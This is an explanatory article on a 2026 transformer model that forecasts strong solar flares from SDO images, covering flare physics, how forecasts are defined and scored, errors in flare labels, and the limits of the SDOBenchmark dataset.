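# The 2026 transformer model that forecasts solar flares from multi-wavelength images of the Sun

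## Solar flares, space storms and the July 2026 report

A solar flare is a sudden burst of radiation from the Sun, powered by energy stored in magnetic fields. Strong flares disturb radio communication on Earth and often accompany eruptions that can damage satellites and power grids, so space-weather services try to forecast them. In July 2026 the press reported that Dunia Alatoom of the University of Jordan and Nikos Nikolaou of University College London had built an AI model that uses recent images of the Sun to identify the places likely to produce a strong flare within the next 24 hours.

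On 4 July, the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал published Oleksandr Haidamashko's article *ШІ прогнозує сонячні спалахи за 24 години* ("AI forecasts solar flares 24 hours ahead"). It links to the American Geophysical Union journal where the two researchers published their results. Everything here about the model comes from that news article.

The model is built around a transformer, a neural network that weighs how relevant each part of its input is to every other part. Its input is a short series of images from the last hours before the forecast. They show one active region, a patch of strong magnetic field on the Sun, in ten channels that include extreme ultraviolet light and a map of the magnetic field. Alatoom and Nikolaou tested the model on SDOBenchmark, a collection of such images from January 2012 to December 2017. According to 24 Канал, the model identified the great majority of the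 dangerous regions and raised few false alarms compared with earlier methods.

Haidamashko gives no figure for either result. Alatoom claims that the approach can reliably identify regions likely to flare strongly while keeping false alarms at an acceptable level, which is a narrower claim than the page's headline that researchers have "finally" learned to forecast flares. The model is not yet a working service. The researchers tested it on past data and plan to adapt it to images of the whole solar disk so that forecasters could use it in daily operation.

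### How an active region stores energy and lets it go

Most flares start in active regions, which usually contain sunspots. Magnetic field lines there rise through the photosphere, the Sun's visible surface, arch into the corona, its thin outer atmosphere, and come back down elsewhere. The gas and the field move together, and which one drags the other depends on the ratio of gas pressure to magnetic pressure. This ratio is β = 8πp/B², where p is the gas pressure and B the field strength. *Calculating Separate Magnetic Free Energy Estimates for Active Regions Producing Multiple Flares* (2013) places the build-up of energy at the photosphere, where β is greater than 1 and the gas moves the field. Churning gas at and below the surface pushes the ends of the magnetic arches around. In the corona β is small, so the field there twists and shears in response to the motion at its ends.

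That twisting stores energy, but only part of a region's magnetic energy can ever power a flare. For any given pattern of sources at the surface there is a field with the least possible energy, the potential field, which needs no electric currents in the corona. The surplus above this minimum is the free energy:

E(free) = E(actual field) − E(potential field)

A region can therefore have a very strong field but little energy to release, if that field is close to its potential state. The energy available for a flare is the extra energy in the coronal currents. *Magnetic reconnection and topological trigger in physics of large solar flares* (2009) distinguishes the slow accumulation of this free energy from the flare itself, a fast release in which the currents change rapidly.

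Magnetic reconnection releases the energy. Field lines that point in opposing directions come together, break and rejoin in a new arrangement. This arrangement is closer to the potential field, so it holds less energy. Some of the difference heats the gas, some sets it in motion as the newly joined lines shorten, and some accelerates electrons and possibly ions to high speed.

*Global Energetics of Solar Flares* (2017) tested whether stored magnetic energy is enough to power a flare and any cloud of plasma thrown off with it. The paper used the untwisting of helical field lines during the flare to estimate how much magnetic energy a region loses, and found that this loss was enough to power both. No other source of energy was necessary, which is evidence against rival explanations such as sound waves or turbulence in the gas.

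In their review *Advances and Challenges in Solar Flare Prediction*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the total energy of a major flare at about 4 × 10³² erg (4 × 10²⁵ joules). About a quarter of that leaves as electromagnetic radiation, mostly visible light, and most of the rest goes into moving plasma and energetic particles. Small flares release roughly a ten-thousandth as much.

### The flare classes

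Forecasters grade flares by their peak brightness in soft X-rays, at wavelengths of 0.1 to 0.8 nanometres, rather than by total energy. The American GOES weather satellites record this brightness near Earth. The upper atmosphere is sensitive to X-rays in this band, so the grade also roughly indicates a flare's immediate effect on radio. The limits below, and the blackout levels beside them, come from *Solar Flares (Radio Blackouts)* by the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center, the US government's space weather forecasting office.

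| Class | Peak soft X-ray flux (watts per square metre) | Radio blackout on Earth's sunlit side |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | below the scale |
| B | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | below the scale |
| C | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | below the scale |
| M | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | minor from M1, moderate from M5 |
| X | 10⁻⁴ and above | strong from X1, severe from X10, extreme from X20 |

Each class starts at ten times the flux of the one below, and the number after the letter multiplies the class's lower limit. An M5 flare peaks at 5 × 10⁻⁵ watts per square metre, half the flux of an X1. The X class has no upper limit, so its numbers can go above 10. An X20 is 200 times as bright as an M1. A C9.9 and an M1.0 differ by only about one per cent in peak flux, but 24 Канал describes the M and X classes as the most dangerous, which includes the M1.0 and excludes the C9.9.

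Strong flares are much rarer than weak ones. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *NOAA Space Weather Scales* lists the average number of radio blackouts in an 11-year solar cycle: about 2,000 at the minor level, 350 at the moderate level, 175 at the strong level, 8 at the severe level and fewer than one at the extreme level. The 2,000 minor blackouts fall on only about 950 days, an average of about two per affected day.

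### Four things that "space storm" can mean

24 Канал describes the model as a way to predict "space storms". The phrase can refer to four different things, which may all follow from one magnetic eruption on the Sun but cause damage in different ways.

The flare's radiation arrives first because it travels at the speed of light, and its effects begin as soon as the flare is visible from Earth. On the side of Earth that faces the Sun, X-rays and extreme ultraviolet light knock electrons loose in the lower part of the ionosphere, the electrically conducting region of the upper atmosphere. The long-distance, high-frequency radio signals (3 to 30 megahertz) that ships and aircraft use normally bend back to the ground from higher, thinner layers. When there are many free electrons lower down, where the air is denser and collisions are more frequent, the signals lose energy on the way and are weakened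 or blocked.

The eruption can also accelerate particles, mostly protons, to a large fraction of the speed of light. Earth's magnetic field steers those that get through it towards the poles. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Solar Radiation Storm* gives the threshold for a solar radiation storm as 10 protons per square centimetre per second per steradian (a unit of solid angle), counting only protons of at least 10 million electronvolts. These particles damage satellite electronics, disrupt radio near the poles, and expose astronauts and passengers on high-altitude polar flights to radiation.

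A coronal mass ejection (CME) is a cloud of magnetised plasma, often weighing billions of tonnes, that leaves the Sun at speeds from under 250 to nearly 3,000 kilometres per second. The more explosive ones begin when a twisted bundle of magnetic field lines in the low corona becomes too stressed and reconnects, usually with an accompanying flare. But flares and CMEs do not always occur together. According to the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Coronal Mass Ejections*, some CMEs come from filaments, which are ribbons of cooler, denser plasma that the magnetic field holds up in the corona, and the US National Weather Service writes that most large eruptions produce a CME. As it travels outward, a fast CME can drive a shock wave that accelerates more particles, adding to the danger for satellites.

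The fourth, the geomagnetic storm, is a major disturbance of Earth's magnetosphere, the region of space that Earth's magnetic field controls. The largest storms begin when a CME arrives and the incoming magnetic field points south, opposite to Earth's, for hours. This orientation lets energy pass efficiently from the solar wind to the magnetosphere. Fast streams in the ordinary solar wind can also cause storms, usually weaker ones, without an eruption. A geomagnetic storm drives harmful currents through power grids and pipelines, disrupts satellite navigation and increases the drag on satellites in low orbits, as the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Geomagnetic Storms* explains.

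Haidamashko opens the article with flares that can disable satellites and leave whole cities without electricity. A geomagnetic storm, not the flare's radiation, causes such blackouts, and the storm usually requires a CME that is both aimed at Earth and magnetised in the right direction. Strong flares are still a concern because, as Camporeale and Berger (2025) note in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, M and X flares often come with large CMEs. But Alatoom and Nikolaou's model forecasts flares, and a correct flare forecast doesn't establish whether a storm will reach Earth.

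### The satellite behind the images

The model's images come from the Solar Dynamics Observatory (SDO), a NASA satellite launched on 11 February 2010. It circles Earth once a day in an inclined orbit that keeps it near the longitude of its ground station in New Mexico, so it can send data down continuously. *The Solar Dynamics Observatory (SDO)* (Pesnell, Thompson and Chamberlin, 2011) lists "anticipating whether flares and CMEs will occur the next day" among the mission's original purposes, and the 2026 model tries to answer almost exactly that question.

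SDO carries three instruments. The Atmospheric Imaging Assembly photographs the Sun in ultraviolet and visible light, the Helioseismic and Magnetic Imager maps magnetic fields and gas motions at the surface, and the Extreme Ultraviolet Variability Experiment measures the Sun's total output at short wavelengths. Together they were expected to deliver about 150,000 full-Sun images and 1.5 terabytes of data a day. No earlier mission had mapped both the strength and the direction of the magnetic field across the whole visible disk so often. For training a neural network, the length and uniformity of the record matter as much as the sharpness of the images.

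The satellite is well past its planned five years, and NASA's *Solar Dynamics Observatory* page lists it as an active mission. Its funding looks less secure. In *Solar Dynamics Observatory Budget Alert*, Cowing (2026) relayed a social media message, not a NASA announcement, about an 18 per cent cut to the mission's 2026 budget, with a request to plan for more. A forecasting method that depends on SDO's images would need either SDO to keep operating or a successor with similar instruments.

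### Why flares are hard to foresee

SDO monitors the Sun's magnetic field all day, and that field powers the flares, but two obstacles make it hard to forecast them from the stored energy. The first is that the energy sits in the corona, while the satellite's magnetic maps show the field at the surface below. Researchers have to reconstruct the coronal field from those surface measurements, and *The Energetics of a Flaring Solar Active Region, and Observed Flare Statistics* (2008) identifies the inability to calculate coronal magnetic energy as a barrier to understanding how a region gains and loses it. Methods for estimating how fast energy flows into a region had improved by then, but the rate of inflow alone does not show how much energy is stored there.

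The second obstacle is identifying what triggers a flare. A region can gather energy for hours or even days with little loss, then release it abruptly. *High-Energy Aspects of Solar Flares* (2011) treats the magnetic source of the energy as long settled, but the trigger as far less clear. Once a region's magnetic field is strongly sheared or twisted, a small disturbance may be enough to start the release, and it is easy to miss in an image of a region many times the size of Earth.

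*Magnetohydrodynamic Simulations for Studying Solar Flare Trigger Mechanism* (2017) tests one of the physical theories of what triggers flares, proposed by Kusano and colleagues, in simulations with a more realistic corona, a step needed for practical forecasting. The theory can account for several observed flares, but forecasting a flare is harder than explaining one that has already happened. To make a forecast from physics, a researcher would have to measure how stable the region is, establish that it holds enough free energy, and turn both into a probability.

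Large active regions can last for several rotations of the Sun, each about 27 days, and produce dozens of significant flares during a single passage across the disk. Flare sizes follow a power law, with many small flares and a few large ones, and this pattern seems to hold both within individual regions and across the whole Sun. So a region may produce an X flare after producing only C flares, or continue producing C flares when it looks ready for an X flare.

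Some warning signs may still appear in the last hours before a flare. *Global Energetics* notes that free energy often rises immediately before a flare starts, and calls this puzzling because reconnection does not predict it. 24 Канал reports that Alatoom and Nikolaou found that changes in the magnetic field over the few hours before a flare carry critical information for the forecast. These may not be the same discovery, since one concerns a calculated energy and the other concerns what helps a neural network sort images. Both are reasons to examine how a region is changing as well as how it looks.

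The model's mistakes fit the idea that the stored energy is partly visible and the trigger mostly is not. The researchers say some of its false alarms come from regions that were ready to erupt but did not do so within the 24 hours. Others come from large, complex sunspot groups that showed every sign of activity but produced only C flares.

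## What counts as predicting a flare

Every flare forecast depends on four choices: the object it covers, the length of the forecast window, the weakest flare that counts, and the form of the answer. Changing any of them can make a correct forecast wrong, even with the same model and images. For example, if a forecast predicts a flare of class M or stronger within 24 hours, it is a false alarm when the region erupts at hour 25 or produces only a C flare.

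Upendran and Ferdousi (2026), in *Machine learning applications in the heliosphere*, write the most common version as a probability. With slightly simplified notation, it is:

p(F≥M between t₀ and t₀ + Δt | observations from t₀ − τ to t₀)

Here t₀ is the forecast time, τ is the stretch of past observations the model receives, and Δt is the forecast window. F≥M is the event that the region produces at least one flare of class M or above, so a region with one M flare in the window counts the same as one with six.

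### Object, window, threshold and answer

A flare forecast covers either one active region or the whole visible disk. Alatoom and Nikolaou's model classifies single regions, so its forecast comes true only if the region in the images flares. A full-disk forecast comes true if any region flares, including one the model gave no weight to. Forecasters can combine regional probabilities into a full-disk probability if they assume that regions flare independently. The chance of at least one flare is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, so five regions with a 10 per cent chance each give about 41 per cent. The assumption isn't quite safe, because a flare in one region may help to set off one in another. *Flaring together* (2024) reports a preferred angular separation between such "sympathetic" flares.

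Full-disk models typically use forecast windows of 12, 24 or 48 hours, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Solar Flare Regression* (2026). *Solar Flares Forecasting Using Time Series and Extreme Gradient Boosting Ensembles* (2020) notes that the US service forecasts flares at or above a given class, while the UK Met Office forecasts specific classes. An X flare would fulfil a forecast of "M or above" but not a forecast of an M flare.

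The threshold also determines how common positive cases are. In the 2020 paper's full-disk data, about 58 per cent of the samples were positive with the threshold at class C. Positive cases are far rarer with the threshold at M. In *Defects and Inconsistencies in Solar Flare Data Sources*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found flares of that strength on about 17 per cent of the dates they examined between 2010 and 2018.

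A yes or no is the simplest forecast, but it leaves out how likely a flare is. *A Deep Learning Approach to Operational Flare Forecasting* (2024) describes a near-real-time system that issues a probability instead. Other models forecast the peak X-ray flux, which SDOBenchmark also uses to label its samples. *A Deep-Learning Approach for Operation of an Automated Realtime Flare Forecast* (Hada-Muranushi, Muranushi and colleagues, 2016) describes an unmanned service that, from August 2015, forecast the highest flux of the next 24 hours and updated the forecast every 12 minutes.

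A peak-flux forecast can be turned into a yes-or-no forecast by applying a class threshold, as *On the optimal prediction of extreme events* (2026) does for the M and X classes. Hu and colleagues checked whether "will there be an M flare?" and "will the flux reach M level?" have the same answer, and found that the answers differed on only 4 of 2,584 dates. This result applies to the Sun as a whole. Forecasts for a single region also require identifying where the X-rays came from.

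The July 2026 model's threshold appears to be class M, since the researchers count regions that produced only C flares among the false alarms. Counting false alarms also implies that the final forecast is a yes or no, even if the model computes a number first.

### A 24-hour window is not 24 hours of warning

The window is the period in which a flare must occur for the forecast to count as right. Lead time is the gap between issuing the forecast and the start of that period, and it is the only warning the forecast guarantees. If the window opens immediately, the lead time is zero. The flare may then come a minute after the forecast or in the last minute of the window, and as Upendran and Ferdousi point out, a fixed-window forecast doesn't distinguish between the two. If flares fell evenly across a 24-hour window, one in 24 correct forecasts would give less than an hour's notice.

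A forecast can guarantee a day of warning only if its window opens at least 24 hours after it is issued. The US and UK services also forecast for 24 to 48 hours and 48 to 72 hours ahead, and Camporeale and Berger verify the American forecasts for each of the three days separately. Some research models are designed to give much shorter notice. *Solar flare forecasting with foundational transformer models* (2025) describes work that forecasts X-ray flux one to five hours ahead.

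The same paper describes a study that measured its forecast window from the beginning of each input sequence rather than the end. If a sequence lasted 12 hours, half of a 24-hour window would have passed by the time the last image arrived. The study reported one of the highest scores to date for models of its type, but its 24-hour forecast is a different task from one that starts at the latest image.

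Models also differ in how often they issue a forecast. The model in *Investigating the Efficacy of Topologically Derived Time Series for Flare Forecasting. II* (2025) predicts every 720 seconds whether a flare will occur in the next 24 hours. To imitate an operational forecast, the researchers then group these predictions by day, from midnight to midnight, and forecast a flare for the next day if even one of a full day's 120 predictions is positive.

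Data delays also shorten the usable window. Hu and colleagues note that near-real-time summaries of SDO's magnetic maps appear within a few hours of the observation, and the better-calibrated versions about a week later. If a test on archived data starts the window at the moment of observation, the model has information that a forecaster would not yet have.

### Forecasting the time to the next flare

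A fixed window discards any information about timing that a model may have learned. The alternative is to forecast T, the time until the next strong flare. Researchers at the University of Bern tried this in *Solar flare forecasting utilizing deep survival analysis* (2025), using a method common in medicine, where it estimates how long patients will live. Their model produces a survival curve:

S(t) = P(T > t)

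S(t) is the probability that the region has still not produced an M or X flare by time t. A fixed-window forecast, such as the chance of a flare within 24 hours, comes from a single point on this curve and equals 1 − S(24). The chance of a flare between hours 12 and 24 is S(12) − S(24).

The curve is S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du), where the hazard h(t) is the momentary rate of flaring in a region that has not yet flared. A neural network estimates how a region's magnetic measurements and recent small flares raise or lower that rate. Training also includes regions with no strong flare within six days, as cases where the waiting time T is known only to exceed six days. The area under the curve up to six days gives an expected waiting time.

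The expected waiting time shrank clearly as an M4.2 flare approached on 14 March 2011, but it showed no trend before an M2.8 flare exactly a year later. For about 26 per cent of flares, it never settled below 10 hours.

The Bern team then converted the output back into categories, with a boundary at 24 hours. On the true skill statistic, where 0 means no skill and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.84 at identifying regions that would not flare, but only 0.54 at identifying those that would flare within 24 hours. It mostly confused these with regions that flared later. The model is therefore better at predicting whether a region will flare than when, which is consistent with how hard the trigger is to see.

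The team balanced the training data by removing quiet regions until they no longer far outnumbered the flaring ones. Quiet regions are much more common on the real Sun, so a 30 per cent chance on the model's curve shouldn't be taken as a 30 per cent chance of a real flare.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a model predicts at noon that a region will flare within 24 hours, and the region produces an M3 flare at 1 p.m. the next day. The noon forecast is a false alarm, but the same forecast issued at 2 p.m. would have been correct. A service that repeated the same forecast every 12 minutes would record a few false alarms followed by a long run of successes, all for one flare. Scoring also needs a rule for when a flare happened, because a flare can start inside the window and peak outside it. Hu and colleagues use the peak time when they match flares to observations.

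The Sun turns by about 13 degrees a day, so a region within 13 degrees of the disk's western edge will rotate out of view before a 24-hour forecast window ends. If it then flares on the far side, satellites near Earth may not record the flare, in which case a correct forecast counts as a false alarm. *Operational solar flare forecasting via video-based deep learning* (2022) stops its forecasts for region 12673 on 9 September 2017, because the region then left the instrument's field of view.

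Many researchers avoid the problem by leaving out regions near the edge of the Sun's disk. Shao and colleagues separate methods that cover only regions near the centre of the disk from those that cover all regions. The restriction has a practical reason, because in the images that Hu and colleagues examined, an average of 11 per cent of the data was missing near the edge, against about 0.01 per cent closer to the centre. But the resulting forecast leaves out a strip on each side of the Sun, and a flare there can still black out radio on Earth.

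If the threshold is set at M, a forecast of a flare counts as a false alarm when a C9.9 follows and a success when an M1.0 follows, although the two are almost equally bright. Hu and colleagues call the class limits arbitrary and see this as an argument for forecasting peak flux, where a near miss counts as only a small error. In their own yes-or-no tests, they leave out C flares and windows with no flare, so their models only have to separate M and X flares from A and B flares. That removes the ambiguity, but also many of the cases that a working forecaster would find hardest.

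When two regions are active at once, a full-disk forecast of a flare is correct if either one flares, but checking a regional forecast requires knowing which one did. If both flare within minutes of each other, their X-rays add up. Two flares that each peak at 6 × 10⁻⁵ watts per square metre at the same moment would register as a single X1.2 flare, although neither region produced an X flare. Whether the regional forecasts were right then depends on how someone divided the total between the two regions.

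### How X-ray readings become labels

Researchers train and test flare models against labels that record which region flared, when, and how strongly. Nearly all of these labels start with the GOES satellites, whose X-ray sensor measures the Sun's total X-ray brightness and does not form an image.

For the current satellites, software smooths a short run of one-minute flux averages and looks for a steepening rise that stands out from the normal scatter. It then fits an exponential curve to the readings and marks the start of a flare if the curve bends upward strongly enough. The highest reading sets the peak time and the class. The flare ends when the flux falls halfway back to the background level.

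The peak X-ray flux used to classify a flare includes emission from every other region on the Sun's disk. *A Convolutional Neural Network-Derived Catalog of Solar Flares from Soft X-Ray Observations* (2026) notes that this inflates flare sizes when the Sun is most active. A flare that adds 8 × 10⁻⁶ watts per square metre counts as roughly a C8 on a quiet Sun. If other regions already supply 2 × 10⁻⁶, the same flare counts as an M1.0.

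The location has to come from elsewhere. *A matter of class and flare* (2026) explains that NOAA's forecasters combine the GOES readings with ground-based telescope observations and assign each flare to the nearest numbered region. Other researchers use SDO's ultraviolet images. *Systematic non-thermal velocity increase preceding soft X-ray flare onset* (2025) subtracts an image taken at the start of each flare from one taken at its peak, blurs the result and takes the brightest point as the location. It excludes flares with several possible locations, which are the cases where two regions are active at once. *ASR* (2025) uses a similar subtraction and finds that overexposed images can put a flare at an implausible latitude.

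### Errors in the flare lists

*ALEXIS* (2025) compared 911 flares in NOAA's list with locations from its own analysis of ultraviolet and X-ray images. The list gave the right time but the wrong location for 133 of them (114 C flares and 19 M flares). Counting a few timing errors as well, *ALEXIS* concludes that users of the list should recheck about 16 per cent of these entries. The figure is about 10 per cent for SolarSoft, a rival list that draws on SDO images. In a regional forecast, a wrong location gives the region that flared the label "quiet" and may give a quiet region the label "flare".

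Hu and colleagues found a more systematic fault in the classes themselves. Until December 2019, NOAA multiplied its operational figures by 0.7 to keep newer satellites consistent with an older one, GOES-7. A flare therefore had to be about 42 per cent brighter than it does today to reach the same class, and an old C9.9 would now be an M1.4. SDOBenchmark's images all date from that period. If its labels come from the uncorrected figures, a flare had to be brighter to count as class M in Alatoom and Nikolaou's test than it does in a current forecast.

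Copies of NOAA's flare list also differ. Many researchers download the list through SunPy, a software package that retrieves it from a shared database. For January 1997 to July 2024, the SunPy version included 289 flares that were missing from NOAA's own archive and omitted 817 that were in it. The two gave different region numbers for 9,842 flares, and the SunPy version assigned more than 3,000 flares to a nonexistent "region 0". Hu and colleagues advise against using the SunPy version for research.

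NOAA also publishes a reprocessed, "science-quality" list without the scaling factor. For 2010 to 2024, it contains 2,497 M flares and 139 X flares, compared with 2,193 and 126 in the operational list. It doesn't include region numbers, but Hu and colleagues linked 72 per cent of its flares to a region by matching them with other lists and with the nearest known regions.

They then checked whether the corrected labels produce better forecasts by training models on data up to 2019 and testing them on later years. In the quiet years 2020 and 2021, the corrected labels did worse. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had a true skill statistic of 0.15 with the corrected labels and 0.37 with the operational list. A neural network scored 0.42 and 0.57, with overlapping ranges. In the active years 2023 and 2024, the corrected labels did better on most measures. Hu and colleagues suspect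 that the missing region numbers cancelled out the benefit, since a flare without a region can't be used to train a regional model. Strong flares were also scarce in 2020 and 2021, so a few events can change those scores a lot.

### Locating flares with FOXES

No existing instrument measures the X-rays from each region with the coverage that forecasters need. *Improving Solar Flare Soft X-ray Classification With FOXES* (Goodwin, March and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer that estimates them from SDO images at seven extreme ultraviolet wavelengths. FOXES estimates the X-ray flux at the moment the images were taken rather than forecasting it.

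The model divides the solar disk into 4,096 patches and estimates a flux for each. In training, the researchers compared only the sum of these estimates with the GOES reading and gave the model no flare locations. It had to learn how much X-ray flux goes with each pattern of ultraviolet light, and the map of patches is a by-product.

On data from August 2023 to September 2025, the model's estimate of the total was off by an average factor of 1.12, so a C5.0 reading would typically come out between C4.5 and C5.6. A simpler model that used only the overall brightness at each wavelength was off by a factor of about 2, so information about where the light comes from evidently improves the estimate.

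Two examples show how FOXES could change flare labels. In the first, GOES recorded a C3.3 flare that FOXES puts at B6.3 after subtracting emission from the rest of the Sun. In the second, the standard database lists one X-class flare in one region, but FOXES finds two simultaneous flares in the upper M range, one in that region and a stronger one in a second region, where the database lists no X-ray flare. This would change the second region's label from no to yes if the forecast threshold were M, and the first region's label from yes to no if it were X.

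An accurate total doesn't prove that the division between regions is right, since many different maps add up to the same number. There are no X-ray classes for individual regions to check the division against. Goodwin and colleagues propose testing the method on days with a single active region, and against images from the X-ray telescope on Japan's Hinode satellite.

FOXES also tends to underestimate the strongest flares, probably because SDO's ultraviolet channels respond poorly to plasma above about 30 million degrees. It estimated an M-class flare at the edge of the disk on 11 April 2024 at only about C2, perhaps because the researchers had cropped out part of the corona where the flare was shining.

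## What images at ten wavelengths show

Alatoom and Nikolaou's model receives ten images for each moment, eight from SDO's Atmospheric Imaging Assembly (AIA) and two from its Helioseismic and Magnetic Imager (HMI). Different images show gas at different temperatures. Because the Sun's atmosphere mostly gets hotter with height, the set roughly shows the region at a series of heights.

The wavelength of the light indicates the temperature of the gas because heat strips electrons from atoms, and the wavelengths an atom emits depend on how many electrons it has lost. Iron that has lost eight electrons emits at 171 ångströms (Å, tenths of a nanometre) and is typical of gas at about 600,000 kelvin. Iron that has lost 22 of its 26 electrons emits near 131 Å and is typical of gas at about 16 million kelvin.

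AIA has seven bands in the extreme ultraviolet and three at longer wavelengths, and the dataset behind the 2026 model uses eight of the ten. The layers and rounded temperatures below come from NASA. The chromosphere is the layer just above the visible surface, and the transition region is where the temperature rises steeply towards that of the corona.

| Band | Layer of the Sun | Typical temperature (kelvin) |
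|---|---|---|
| HMI, 6173 Å | photosphere | 5,000 |
| AIA 4500 and 1700 Å | photosphere | 5,000 |
| AIA 304 Å | chromosphere, transition region | 50,000 |
| AIA 1600 Å | upper photosphere, transition region | 100,000 |
| AIA 171 Å | quiet corona, upper transition region | 600,000 |
| AIA 193 Å | corona; hot flare plasma | 1.3 million; 20 million |
| AIA 211 Å | corona above active regions | 2 million |
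| AIA 335 Å | corona above active regions | 2.5 million |
| AIA 94 Å | flaring regions | 6 million |
| AIA 131 Å | flaring regions | 10 to 16 million |

According to UK Solar Physics, gas at a range of temperatures contributes to every AIA channel, so one channel alone can't reliably show how hot the gas is. At 94 Å, for example, most of the light from the quiet Sun comes from a much cooler form of iron than the one that dominates in a flare. Comparing a bright patch at 94 Å with the same patch in other channels helps to determine its temperature.

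### Magnetic boundaries at the surface

HMI photographs the Sun's surface at several wavelengths across a single spectral line of iron in visible light. From these images, researchers derive ordinary pictures of the surface, maps of gas motion, and maps of the magnetic field, called magnetograms. Forecasters look in magnetograms for the polarity inversion line, the boundary between a patch where the field points out of the Sun and one where it points in. *SuryaBench* (Roy, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), a newer collection of SDO data, describes these boundaries as critical sites for storing and releasing energy.

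A flare is more likely when the boundary between strong magnetic patches is long, and more likely still when the boundary is sheared. In a region with little free energy, field lines cross the boundary by roughly the shortest route. If the gas on the two sides slides in opposite directions, the lines end up running almost along the boundary, and the region has more energy to release.

A short program can find these boundaries. Roy and colleagues mark every pixel where the field is stronger than 50 gauss, separately for the positive and negative directions, and discard patches of fewer than 100 pixels. They then expand the remaining patches slightly. The inversion lines are where positive and negative patches now overlap.

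Shear is harder to read from a single image. A greyscale magnetogram has one number per pixel, which gives the strength of the field along the line of sight but not its full direction. A model with no other magnetic data would have to infer shear from how the patches move and the shapes of the loops above them.

Region 13842 is an example of what SDO can detect before a large flare. It produced an X7.1 flare on 1 October 2024 and an X9.0 flare 38 hours later. *Magnetic Evolution of Highly-Sheared Region in Active Region 13842* (2026) reports that the region developed rapidly after it came into view around 28 September, as new magnetic field rose through the surface. By noon on 3 October, minutes before the X9.0 flare, its sheared boundary had lengthened, and AIA's 94 Å images showed a hot S-shaped structure above it, which is how a twisted bundle of field lines usually looks.

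### Hot loops and small brightenings

Gas in the corona moves easily along magnetic field lines but hardly at all across them, so glowing loops trace the field. According to NASA's *Sun Primer*, images at 171 Å show these loops, those at 211 and 335 Å show hotter, magnetically active parts of the corona, and those at 131 Å show the hottest material in a flare. A forecaster would look for loops that are already hot or that flicker. NASA also reports that a team led by Emily Mason of Predictive Sciences examined loops near 50 strong flares at the Sun's edge. In the hours before a flare, the loops above flaring regions varied in brightness much more than those above regions that did not flare.

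The 304 and 1600 Å bands cover the lower layers of the atmosphere, where the feet of the loops can brighten as energy reaches them from above. Small hot brightenings higher up, seen at 131 Å, have served as a warning sign since at least 2018. That year, Nishizuka, Sugiura and colleagues included them among 79 hand-picked features in *Deep Flare Net (DeFN) model for solar flare prediction*, and also gave their network the 131 Å brightness one and two hours before each image.

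Leka, Dissauer and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of such signs in *Properties of Flare-Imminent versus Flare-Quiet Active Regions*. They used 32,067 samples, each covering one region on one day between June 2010 and December 2018. Each sample contained seven bursts of images an hour apart, and each burst had 11 images taken 72 seconds apart in each of eight AIA bands. They reduced the images to 160 measures of brightness and how it changed, then tested which measures separated regions that flared within the next 6 or 24 hours from those that did not.

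The 94 Å band supplied the most useful measures, perhaps because it responds to gas in more than one state. Regions about to flare tended to have small, short-lived brightenings, and once a region had started producing flares, its coronal gas seemed to stay hot. But some of the signal only reflected a region's size. Total brightness helped to identify coming flares and average brightness did not, as would happen if large regions flare more often.

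Trends over the six hours of images were informative, but no more informative than the region's state at the end. This casts some doubt on the idea that a forecast needs a sequence of images. It doesn't contradict Alatoom and Nikolaou's report that recent changes in the magnetic field matter, because in this test Leka and colleagues measured light from the Sun's atmosphere, not the field below it.

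### SDOBenchmark

The figures here for SDOBenchmark, the public dataset on which Alatoom and Nikolaou tested their model, come from i4Ds' *SDOBenchmark*, the web page of the group that published it. There are 8,336 samples for training and 886 for testing. A complete sample has four time steps, taken in the hours before the forecast, and each step has ten images of 256 by 256 pixels. One sample therefore holds

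4 × 10 × 256 × 256 = 2,621,440 pixel values

or about 2.6 million. That is a lot of input for a single answer, though one full-disk AIA image at its original resolution has more than six times as many pixels.

The label is the peak X-ray flux within the next 24 hours, in watts per square metre. It ranges from 10⁻⁹, for a quiet Sun, to 10⁻³ (class X10), which i4Ds calls the largest flare in a decade.

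SDOBenchmark has fewer than 10,000 samples, which is small for image recognition. *Deep Space Weather Model* (2025) introduced *FlareBench*, a collection for full-disk forecasts with 95,837 samples from June 2011 to November 2022. SDOBenchmark is smaller partly because its creators deliberately kept only a few dissimilar samples from each active region. They also put different regions in the training and test sets. Both choices were meant to prevent a model from doing well by recognising a region it had already seen.

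They also warn against the usual ways of enlarging a small dataset. They consider flipping an image top to bottom acceptable because they know of no difference between active regions in the two hemispheres. Flipping it left to right, however, reverses the Sun's rotation, which matters once a model compares images from different times.

Another limit of SDOBenchmark is that its images end in 2017, so a test on it includes none of the strong flares of 2024. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, i4Ds created the dataset's code repository in February 2018 and last changed it in April 2020.

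### Gaps, compression and darkening

Many samples lack some of their images. A model has to handle missing images without learning to treat them as evidence for or against a flare, which could happen if images were missing more often at some times than others.

The images that are present have lost some detail because SDOBenchmark stores them as JPEG files. AIA records 16,384 levels of brightness, while an ordinary JPEG has 256 per pixel, so detail is lost in either the faint or the bright parts of the image. JPEG compression also discards fine texture. The small brightenings that Leka and colleagues found informative are among the features most likely to be lost. *A Machine Learning Dataset Prepared From the NASA Solar Dynamics Observatory Mission* (2019) describes similar problems in an earlier collection of compressed "quicklook" images, which had a reduced range of brightness and no correction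 for the ageing of the instrument.

Ageing is a serious problem for AIA. *Multi-Channel Auto-Calibration for the Atmospheric Imaging Assembly using Machine Learning* (dos Santos, Bose and colleagues, 2020) compares images from May 2010 with uncorrected ones from August 2019. The later images are dimmer, most of all at 304 and 335 Å. Organic material escaping from the telescope's structure may have settled on the optics, or years of extreme ultraviolet light may have made the detectors less sensitive.

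The channels fade at different rates because a thin film of hydrocarbons absorbs much more light above 300 Å than below 150 Å. *Photometric and Thermal Cross-calibration of Solar EUV Instruments* (2013) estimates that a layer thin enough to leave the 94 Å channel almost unaffected could halve the brightness at 304 Å, although the two channels share a telescope. The same solar gas would therefore produce a different mix of brightnesses in 2012 than in 2017, which undermines the comparisons between channels that a multi-wavelength model is supposed to exploit.

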